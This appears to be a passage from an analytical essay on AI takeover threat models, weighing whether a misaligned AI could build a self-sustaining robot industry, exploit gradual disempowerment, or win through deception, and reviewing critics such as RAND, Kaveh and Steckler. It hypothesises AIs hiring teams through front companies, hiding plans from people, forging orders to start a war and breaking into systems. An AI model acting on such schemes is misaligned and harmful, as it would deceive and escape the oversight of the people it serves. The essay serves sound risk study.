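*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that a large population of superhuman AIs would likely have technology like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would make AIs much better very quickly. But it says almost nobody has taken a particular machine, made definite assumptions about the AIs working on it, and estimated how long they would need. Until someone does this for nanomachines, both Cotra's estimate of a year or two and titotal's of 60 years are guesses,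 and titotal's assumes that research doesn't speed up.

If the AI does need a long laboratory programme, people have a chance to notice it, and titotal thinks they would have a very good chance of stopping it if they bothered to look. But titotal, a physicist, went looking for this kind of research and missed CBN's work, even though the company wasn't hiding it. The collaboration's subject almost vanished from the scientific literature after 2013, which titotal took as a sign that the work had more or less stopped. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that Allis and his colleagues had been filing patent applications instead of submitting journal articles.

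But CBN needed dozens of skilled people, as well as microscopes that run close to absolute zero. An AI could perhaps hire such a team through a front company and let them believe they were doing ordinary research. It would then depend on human workers for years, though its aim was to stop needing them, and any of them might become suspicious. Robots that could run the laboratory would remove this dependence, but an AI with robots that capable might not need nanomachines.

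## Could machines build an industrial base that no longer needs people?

An AI runs on computers that need constant electricity and new parts every few years. People currently supply both by mining copper, mending power lines and swapping out broken servers. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, power grids would soon fail and the AI would stop running. An AI could therefore outlast humanity only if it first replaced these workers.

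An AI that got rid of people and carried on without them would need machines that can generate power, make chips and repair one another. Nanomachines would be one way to get them, but ordinary robots, mines and factories would also do. The risk therefore remains even if nanomachines are impossible or AI never becomes vastly cleverer than humans. Conventional machinery would lack the secrecy and speed that nanomachines might offer, because robot factories take years to build and satellites can photograph them.

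An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need robots. One that already controlled governments and companies could keep people working by paying or forcing them, and humanity would then be disempowered before the robots existed. But workers can strike, sabotage equipment or organise a revolt, so the AI would still be safer if it could replace them.

### How small could the start be?

An AI might try to save time by attacking first and rebuilding from whatever was left, roughly as the AI in Clymer's story does. In the most extreme version, it starts with one robot, a roomful of computers and a roof covered in solar panels. The robot builds a second from scrap, the two build two more, and so on.

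The robots would be much harder to keep going than the solar panels, which typically last 25 to 30 years. A robot made from old car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and would build something clumsier still, while the original wore out. A thousand robots would have much better odds than one, because they could repair each other and keep working if some were lost. Nobody knows how many would be enough, and an AI that started with too few would eventually stop running when its computers failed.

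Waiting until the machines could support themselves would avoid that gamble, but it would give people more time to discover the AI's plan.

The AI would have to replace many workers. *Tesla looks to build $10B solar cell manufacturing site in Texas* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla is considering a $10 billion factory that would create more than 9,700 jobs. The factory would make solar cells, which are just one component of one kind of power supply.

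### Building like termites

Termites are a partial counterexample to the idea that replacing all these people would take very capable robots and a detailed central plan. They build mounds that can be several metres tall, mostly from the soil around them, although a worker is usually less than a centimetre long and no termite knows what the finished mound should look like.

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term stigmergy for coordination without a central plan, in which each worker responds to what others have already built. In the classic account, a termite is more likely to drop its pellet of soil where others have recently dropped theirs, so small heaps attract more soil and grow into pillars. The colony can lose many workers without having to reorganise, and more can join without instructions.

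Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal built robots that work in a similar way and described them in a 2014 paper in Science, *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*. Unlike termites, the robots need a person to specify the finished structure in advance. A computer turns that design into traffic rules. Each robot then carries one block at a time, climbs over what is already there, and puts its block down wherever the rules allow. It senses only the blocks and robots close to it, and nobody has to direct the robots while they work.

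These robots used special blocks that people had made for them. Later robots have begun to use rougher material. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that an autonomous excavator had scanned, picked up and stacked boulders to make a dry-stone wall 65 metres long.

Companies are now trying to sell this kind of automation. TerraFirma, founded by former SpaceX engineers, refits excavators, bulldozers and loaders to work semi-autonomously, according to Gribbins (2026) in *TerraFirma Thinks the Road to Mars Starts with Automating Your Excavator*. Another start-up, 1872, plans to open a prototype factory in 2027 where AI and robots would weld steel structures for data centres and nuclear reactors. It aims for 80% autonomy, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Бывшие инженеры SpaceX строят роботизированный завод для стальных деталей*.

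The comparison with termites works well for earthworks, walls and rows of solar panels, where a large job consists of many similar small ones. It works badly for precision parts such as gears, which can't tolerate the small errors that a termite mound can. Termite colonies also make their own workers out of food, an advantage no construction robot has.

### How much can the machines make for themselves?

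Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own parts and supplies that a self-replicating system can make. A system with 100% closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside. At 95%, someone else has to provide the other 5%, and that amount grows as the system does.

Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery that can double itself every year. After 20 doublings it has

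1,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1 billion tonnes

If 5% of the mass of every new machine has to come from outside the AI's industrial base, the AI will need to import about 50 million tonnes in total, half of it in the final year.

If the outside world can or will supply only 1 million tonnes a year, the machines can add at most 20 million tonnes a year, because 1 million is 5% of 20 million. They reach this limit after about 15 years, when they weigh some 33 million tonnes. After that, they grow by the same amount each year instead of doubling, so reaching a billion tonnes takes nearly 50 more years instead of five.

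A 1980 NASA summer study examined closure in detail for a factory on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of machinery, which would use lunar soil to build a copy of itself in about a year. The factory would make most of its own parts, but the designers expected to keep sending some from Earth, especially electronics.

Electronics are still the hardest part. Making the most advanced chips takes extremely pure materials, thousands of skilled people, and printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. The weight of the chips doesn't reflect this difficulty. If a robot needs 100 grams of them, a million robots need 100 tonnes, about one cargo plane's load.

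An AI could stockpile chips before it turned against its suppliers. The stockpile would help it keep a fixed number of machines running, but would do less to support growth. If its robot population doubled every year, a stockpile twice as large would last only one more year.

The AI might also accept worse chips. People designed today's supply chain to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply, and a simpler one might be enough for an AI that didn't care about cost. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which is far too slow for mass production but doesn't need ASML's most complicated machines. The resulting chips would probably be fewer and slower, and the AI would have to run on them. They might still be good enough, depending on how much computing power it takes to control a robot, but nobody knows how much that is for robots that can do most human jobs.

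Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a small gap in automation matters less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that somebody would probably have automated the last task by then.

This is a good argument about economic growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could do without people. An economy that is 95% automated can grow 20-fold and still stop if the people doing the other 5% of the work walk out. The last few per cent may therefore matter more to an AI planning a takeover than everything it has already automated, especially if they include chip-making.

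### How quickly could a machine economy grow?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They suggest nanotechnology might eventually cut this time to days or weeks, though they call that very speculative.

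Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from government statistics. Every few years the United States compiles input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Binder used both sets of tables to calculate the fastest rate at which 402 industries could grow together if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into making more machines, factories and power stations.

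He found that output would double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

The present economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace things that wear out. Building many more factories would also achieve little, because nobody would be available to work in them, but robots would remove that limit. Binder's calculation requires no new science beyond AI that can do human work, and he thinks better production methods would make growth faster than his figures suggest.

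The estimate assumes AI that can do essentially all the work in these industries, which no current system can. It is also based on average American methods in 2017, which may be a poor guide to making the most advanced chips, since so many of them come from Taiwan. The yearly doubling applies to an economy already designed for growth. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's economy. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

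An AI's hidden workshop of 1,000 tonnes would take 20 years to grow to a billion tonnes, even if it made everything it needed and doubled in mass every year. At the same rate, an AI that people had already put in charge of a million tonnes of machinery would get there in ten. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to get permission to build, and to start with existing factories.

### How many robots are there?

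The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots factories made in 2025 and how quickly production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
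| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but that trend is probably the least reliable. It started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. Gearboxes would run short first. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else buys any of the gearboxes. Manufacturers could expand production, since these gearboxes don't need the extreme precision of chips.

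Building new factories also takes time, typically 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest. About 40,000 people would be needed to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed would do about as much as four people on 40-hour weeks. A year's output of 10 million could therefore replace perhaps 40 million of the hundreds of millions of people who work in mining, manufacturing and construction.

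These estimates leave out robots that help build more robots, and they are based on ordinary human managers running the expansion. Both choices make the estimates too low for a world with very capable AI, though making the gearboxes and building the first factories would still take time. As of 2026, the machines that would replace industrial workers mostly don't exist yet, and people make nearly all of the ones that do.

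### Building with permission

An AI might not have to hide any of this, because companies would want robots that worked more cheaply than people. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. He expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. Factories might even employ more people for a while.

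Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to achieve a lasting ban on the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another state. If the United States banned them, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will produce four times as much, including weapons.

This sort of rivalry drives *AI 2027*, the best-known story of a robot-built takeover, which Daniel Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the version that ends in disaster, the United States and China race each other and give their AIs the resources to industrialise as fast as possible. Robots build factories that make more robots, largely in special economic zones where ordinary regulations don't apply. People can see this happening, and many profit from it, but they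 don't know that the AIs in charge are misaligned.

The AI kills people only at the end of the story. In the passage that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, it releases several biological weapons at once, and drones kill most of the survivors. This is a version of the weapons route, but the AI can safely use the weapons only because its robots no longer depend on people for maintenance. If people prevented the biological attack but changed nothing else, they would still face an AI that controlled most of the world's industry.

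By that point, switching the machines off would also be hard, because people would depend on them to grow food and run the power grid. A shutdown might harm people about as much as it harmed the AI, so an emergency switch is most useful before people come to depend on the machines it controls.

Some people already oppose the construction, though usually for other reasons. Wennerberg describes a divide between activists worried about extinction and people who protest against data centres because of their immediate, material effects. A local protest can delay an AI's growth whatever the protesters think about an AI takeover. But if Binder is right, much of the construction will move to places where fewer people object.

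### Would logistics get in the way?

The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that people who write these scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer they could hack. His main example is AI 2027. He accepts that a collective of robots could be more capable than the best humans, but doubts that it could build a civilisation of machines and kill everyone on anything like the story's schedule. He argues that moving the necessary material around the world takes a long time, that supplies of it are limited, and that somebody would notice the preparations for a coordinated global attack.

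Transport is a serious problem for an AI working alone, but if people are helping, the AI can use the transport they already have. Ships carry more than 10 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so the 50 million tonnes of imports in the earlier example, spread over 20 years, would add little. Moving the full billion tonnes of machinery, and the ore to make it, would be a much larger job, but the machines would also build trucks and ships.

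Materials also seem less likely to limit growth than Kaveh suggests. Binder reports that mining makes up only about 1% of output in his model, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown a few times over, but electricity could replace it. Individual parts, such as gearboxes and chips, are more likely to slow growth.

Kaveh's argument about the date is stronger. AI 2027 sets the takeover in 2030, when the AI wants the land for "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Binder, who expects explosive growth, still thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double. Denain and Rivière's estimates would give the world several million new humanoids by the end of 2030, but replacing people everywhere would take hundreds of millions of workers. An AI might manage with far fewer if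 it only wanted to maintain its own computers, but it would still need the chip factories. Finishing by 2030 would take an extraordinary speed-up. Kaveh extends his conclusion to the foreseeable future, but delays of a few years don't support that. If the amount of machinery doubled every year, a plan that needed a thousand times as much would take only ten years longer.

If people had given an AI permission to run factories, the owners would advertise them openly. People would still have to discover that the AI intended to use the factories against humanity, and photographs wouldn't show that. Kaveh's point still applies to the final attack, which the AI would have to prepare in secret. But a factory or laboratory in an economy run by machines would have few human employees to notice anything odd.

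In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) raises a related objection. He considers several ways an AI could arm itself, including building its own factories, seizing automated ones and persuading people to make weapons for it. He thinks an AI might overcome any one of the obstacles but probably not all of them, and that the physical ones would take long enough for the world to become much more alert. As a company commander in the US Army, he was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including helicopters and drones. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

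Armed forces also change slowly. Steckler points out that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. So soldiers might still be able to resist long after factories stopped needing workers. This is a better safeguard against a quick takeover than a slow one. An army that keeps its old equipment is hard to hack, but within a few years it could face an industry that makes many times more weapons than its own suppliers do.

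Steckler's argument about combined odds is strongest when the obstacles are independent. If an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each of five obstacles, and success at one doesn't change its odds at the others, its chance of getting past all five is about 3%. But cheap robots would help with several obstacles at once, because they would bring in money, give governments a reason to relax the rules, and lead armies to buy more automated weapons. The combined chance could then be much higher than 3%, though nobody has good figures for any of the obstacles.

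### Losing influence without a plot

People might lose control even if no AI planned to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to listen to them.

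If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster competitors. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon take, and employers would have less reason to train them, so human skills would decline even before machines could do the jobs. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist, because companies that grew rich from automation could use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion.

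People might not be poor at first. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while human incomes grow tenfold. People are much richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call a worse case absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. This is the slow version of the danger Bales described, in which an AI leaves people too little to live on without needing to control them.

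Competition between companies could push people out even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. There might never be a moment when people noticed an attack and fought back. Landlords in early modern England similarly enclosed common land field by field, often with the law on their side, and villagers who depended on it had few ways to stop them.

If people still owned the machines, they could vote to share what the machines produced. Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, and that the main obstacles would be political. But he also worries that full automation could let every government ignore its citizens, as rulers who live off oil often can.

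Oil states also offer some hope. Norway has earned a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably largely because it was a stable one before it found any. Countries might likewise do better if they decide who will own the machines, and how to tax them, while they still depend on human workers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country, so it has never faced the full problem. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

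A misaligned AI could exploit such a change without having started it. It would have no secret factories for inspectors to find, and perhaps no reason to do anything suspicious until people had very little left to bargain with.

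## Why is it hard to judge such plans before anyone tries them?

Nobody has seen an AI attempt any of these four routes, so estimates of its chances of success rest on argument. People who expect an AI to succeed mostly reason from how intelligent it would be, and don't claim to know what it would do. Their critics usually take one plan at a time and look for steps that would fail. Both sides can reason well and still reach very different estimates.

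### Losing to a stronger player

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine playing chess against the program Stockfish 17. They couldn't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as Stockfish, but they could easily predict that it would win. They think that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, it likewise becomes harder to guess its next step but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

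This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI couldn't take over because they can't think of a way to do it. But people can predict Stockfish's win because chess programs have played enormous numbers of games. Chess ratings turn such results into predictions. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 99.7% for a lead of 1,000. No AI has a record like this in politics, war or manufacturing. An AI that was much better than all of humanity at getting its way would presumably get its way, but that is close to being true by definition. The real disagreement is about whether an AI could become that good, and chess doesn't help to settle it.

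Even a much stronger player can lose from a bad enough starting position. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, puts the chess program AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500, compared with 2,500 for a grandmaster. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so playing without a queen should reduce AlphaZero's strength to about 1,500. Under the rating formula, the grandmaster could then expect to score 99.7% against it. This estimate comes from arithmetic rather than real games, and a program trained to play without a queen might do much better. Still, a misaligned AI would probably start well behind, with no army or territory, and its opponents could switch off its computers.

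An AI would also have less information about the world than a player has about a chessboard. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, both players can see every piece all the time. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and each game gave it a clear result to learn from. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. An AI trying to start a war couldn't see what each president intended, and it might wait months to find out whether a forgery had worked.

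Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, also doubt that an AI could win by playing "3-dimensional chess", partly because they think predictions are very hard.

The chess argument applies to tasks with stable rules and quick results, such as breaking into computer systems. The objection applies to plans that depend on how particular people will react to something new, so it counts most against starting a war or killing a leader. Nanomachines fall in between, because the laws of physics are as fixed as the rules of chess, but engineers can learn many of the facts they need only by experiment.

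Chance and hidden facts are a bigger problem for a sudden attack than for a slow accumulation of power, which depends less on accurate predictions. An AI with money, several groups of human allies and computers in many countries could survive a lot of bad luck it hadn't predicted. If people had put it in charge of factories, it could correct its mistakes year after year.

### Long stories and short lists

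A story with many steps often seems more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

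Clymer's story of an AI-provoked war could mislead readers in the same way. The AI has to deceive Washington, deceive Beijing, get a warship to obey a forged order, and keep the war going. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen only 24% of the time. Each step explains the next, which makes the story easier to believe even though adding steps can only lower its probability.

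Critics who show that every published story is unlikely may wrongly conclude that the danger is small. An AI could also provoke a war in ways that Clymer never described, and each of these adds to the total risk.

How much they add depends on what the routes have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five routes, that each has a 2% chance of success, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

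1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose that no route can work unless the AI manages to run somewhere for months without anyone noticing, and that this has a 5% chance. If it does manage this, each route has a 40% chance. Each route is still 2% likely overall, because 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only

0.05 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 4.6%

| Number of routes | Total if the routes are independent | Total if all need the same condition |
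|---|---|---|
| Four (people block one) | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Five | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Ten (five more exist) | 18.3% | 5.0% |

Five unknown routes nearly double the danger if all the routes are independent. But if every route depends on the AI being able to hide, which has a 5% chance, the total can never exceed 5%, so extra routes add little. Blocking a single route also does little. Halving the chance that the AI can hide, however, halves the total to 2.3%.

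The calculation assumes that an AI could try one route after another. If a failed attempt would expose the AI, it gets only one try, and its chance in the second case is 2% no matter how many routes it can choose from, unless one is better than the rest.

Safeguards can also share a weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against assuming that layers of protection fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would fail together 0.1% of the time. But if all three rely on the same monitoring software, and an AI has a 5% chance of disabling it, they will fail together at least 5% of the time.

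### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a 2025 RAND study in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could kill everyone. Vermeer, the scientist, was sceptical and had proposed the project. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. One convincing scenario would have disproved it. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and didn't count disasters that left survivors.

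They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects some people would survive even if it launched all the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

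The team couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. With a deadlier attack, an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Changing the climate was the clearest challenge to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls this a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. The team also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods.

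Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail, though Vermeer thinks people might build one that had them, even unintentionally.

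An AI would need less to disempower humanity than to cause extinction. It wouldn't need the goal of killing anyone, or the ability to survive without people if they kept working for it. It would still need influence over physical systems, and it would have to hide from people or win them over until they could no longer stop it. So we can't infer much about how hard disempowerment would be from the finding that extinction would be very hard.

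*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes this objection with an example from the Second World War. In 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. By this count, Germany gained control by killing about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory adds that an AI in control could take any amount of time to cause extinction, if that was its goal.

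The count leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI able to destroy a city might not be able to govern one. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. To make its control last, an AI would have to leave no country able to free the others. The example is good evidence that taking control can kill far fewer people than extinction would, but not that control would be easy to keep.

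### Harm that lasts

People who estimate the danger often have different outcomes in mind. Some give a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, and others also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

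Definitions explain only part of the gap between estimates like these. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. Two of the guests, LeCun and Yampolskiy, agreed about what AI could currently do and both regarded human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. These guests may not be typical of experts, but the result suggests that knowing more about today's systems wouldn't be enough to settle the argument.

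In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki published a failure-mode analysis, which is a search for the points where a system's protections could break down. They try to make the question of recovery more exact by separating evidence that AI could cause serious harm from evidence that the harm would be permanent. For example, research on how a local failure can spread through connected infrastructure is evidence that a large disruption is possible, but not that people could never rebuild.

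The two researchers consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and disempowerment. In simplified form, they write the total risk as

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. They give no estimates, but invented numbers help to show what the formula means. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 90%, catastrophes contribute 1% to the total. If there is also a 2% chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 3%, and most of it comes from a change that might never look like a disaster.

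Permanent disempowerment is difficult to prove, even after an AI has taken control. People who hadn't regained control of their future after 50 years might still do so later. A convincing argument that the loss is permanent has to explain why they couldn't.

Wars and assassinations have happened many times, so there is plenty of evidence of the harm they can do. But countries usually recover from them, which makes it hard to argue that either would disempower humanity for good. An industrial base run by machines has never existed, so nobody knows whether one could. But if one did, people might never regain control, because they could not stop the machines by refusing to work and would have far fewer weapons than the machines could make.

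In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tried to write out the steps from cause to harm in six models. Each begins with a hazard (a possible source of harm), which leads to an event and then to a consequence. Four of the models are the most relevant here.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | An AI that can help to make them | Someone releases one | Mass injury and death |
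| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | They replace human workers | People lose their autonomy |
| Conflict between states | Unstable international relations | Almost anything | War |

Chin drew the steps to a biological weapon from earlier research and marked several places where people could intervene, but took the steps to a sudden loss of control from a work of fiction. Chin notes that people who warn of a sudden takeover seldom spell out how it would physically happen. They argue that it is the default result of building a superintelligence, and their main remedy is to stop before anyone builds one. The missing steps may not matter much if that argument is right, but if it is wrong, no later steps have been described that anyone could check or interrupt.

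Chin gives only one example of each pathway and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The biological pathway is easier to map out because researchers have studied it more, but that doesn't make it more likely.

### Why ordinary evidence is missing

Car makers crash cars to find out how they fail, but nobody can safely let a capable AI try to take over a country. Developers can test some of the abilities it would need, but a takeover would also depend on how thousands of people and organisations reacted, and they might behave very differently in a real emergency than in a test.

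There are no past cases to count either. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. But nobody could have survived to record a human extinction, so people would find none in their history however lucky they had been. New technologies also do things that have never happened before, as nuclear weapons did when they first destroyed a city in August 1945.

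Chin looks for looser precedents. In 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected president, ending 46 years of democratic rule. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading turned one large sale into a collapse that briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. The coup is evidence that a government can quickly lose control to a force it relies on, and the crash is evidence that automated systems can interact in ways nobody intended. But people carried out the coup, and military rule ended after 17 years. Since both losses were temporary, neither case is much evidence about whether humanity could lose control permanently.

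Long delays make it hard for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. The *Red teaming* post describes forecasts more than about five years ahead as almost useless for policy, because their accuracy is so hard to judge. Someone who predicts a takeover by 2045 may have to wait until then to be proved wrong. Meanwhile, a misaligned AI that was waiting until it was strong enough might behave just like a trustworthy one.

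Writers who have thought of a dangerous plan have good reason not to publish it. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, leave out anything that would help someone carry out an attack. But this means readers can't tell whether a writer is withholding a good plan or doesn't have one. One reader commented on the Observatory's reply to RAND that it needed a concrete example, and another asked why it hadn't begun with a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory had suggested that an AI could manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money, but hadn't developed either idea into a plan. More detail would have let readers check the argument, but could also have helped someone who wanted to carry out such a plan.

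Trusted reviewers could examine detailed plans in private and publish only their conclusions. The public would have to rely on the reviewers' judgement, but that judgement would be better evidence than a writer's assurance that a plan exists.

### Can anything count against the claim?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of defending a theory that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable, but argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about weaker systems. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior by today's AIs as role-playing that reveals little about the AIs' real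 goals. By that logic, they argue, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

Their complaint is mainly about what AIs would want, but claims about what AIs could do can be just as hard to refute. Whenever a critic finds a fatal flaw in one plan, a defender can answer that a cleverer AI would find a different plan. Even if Kaveh were right about every delay in moving materials, it wouldn't change the mind of someone who argues this way.

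One reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence should count. People do often have to act on theory. Nobody needs to see a full nuclear war to know it would be terrible, but that judgement relies on observations, including what nuclear bombs did to two cities. A theory about something that has never happened is much more convincing if people have tested its parts.

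The best reply to the charge is therefore to divide the claim into parts that tests could prove wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest replacing the question of how probable extinction is with three measurements: how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how well essential services recover after a disruption. If people detected 90% of attempts in time and stopped 80% of those, 28% of all attempts would get through. With both rates at 50%, three-quarters would get through. Results from today's systems might not apply to more capable ones, but they would at least replace some of the guesses.

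For this to work, people have to say in advance which results would change their minds. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely might agree to lower their estimate if AI agents became much better at long tasks but no better at hiding what they were doing, or if factories kept needing people for the last few per cent of the work. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should also name results that would raise their estimate. Otherwise both sides can fit almost anything into their views. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Yudkowsky and Soares could have called it the kind of behaviour they had warned about, while Barnett and colleagues could have called it the kind of problem that developers notice and fix.

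The opposite claim, that no AI could ever disempower humanity, is no easier to test. People could be sure of it only if very capable, hostile AIs kept trying and failing. Being unable to test the whole claim is a good reason to distrust a probability as extreme as 99.99%, and equally one very close to zero.

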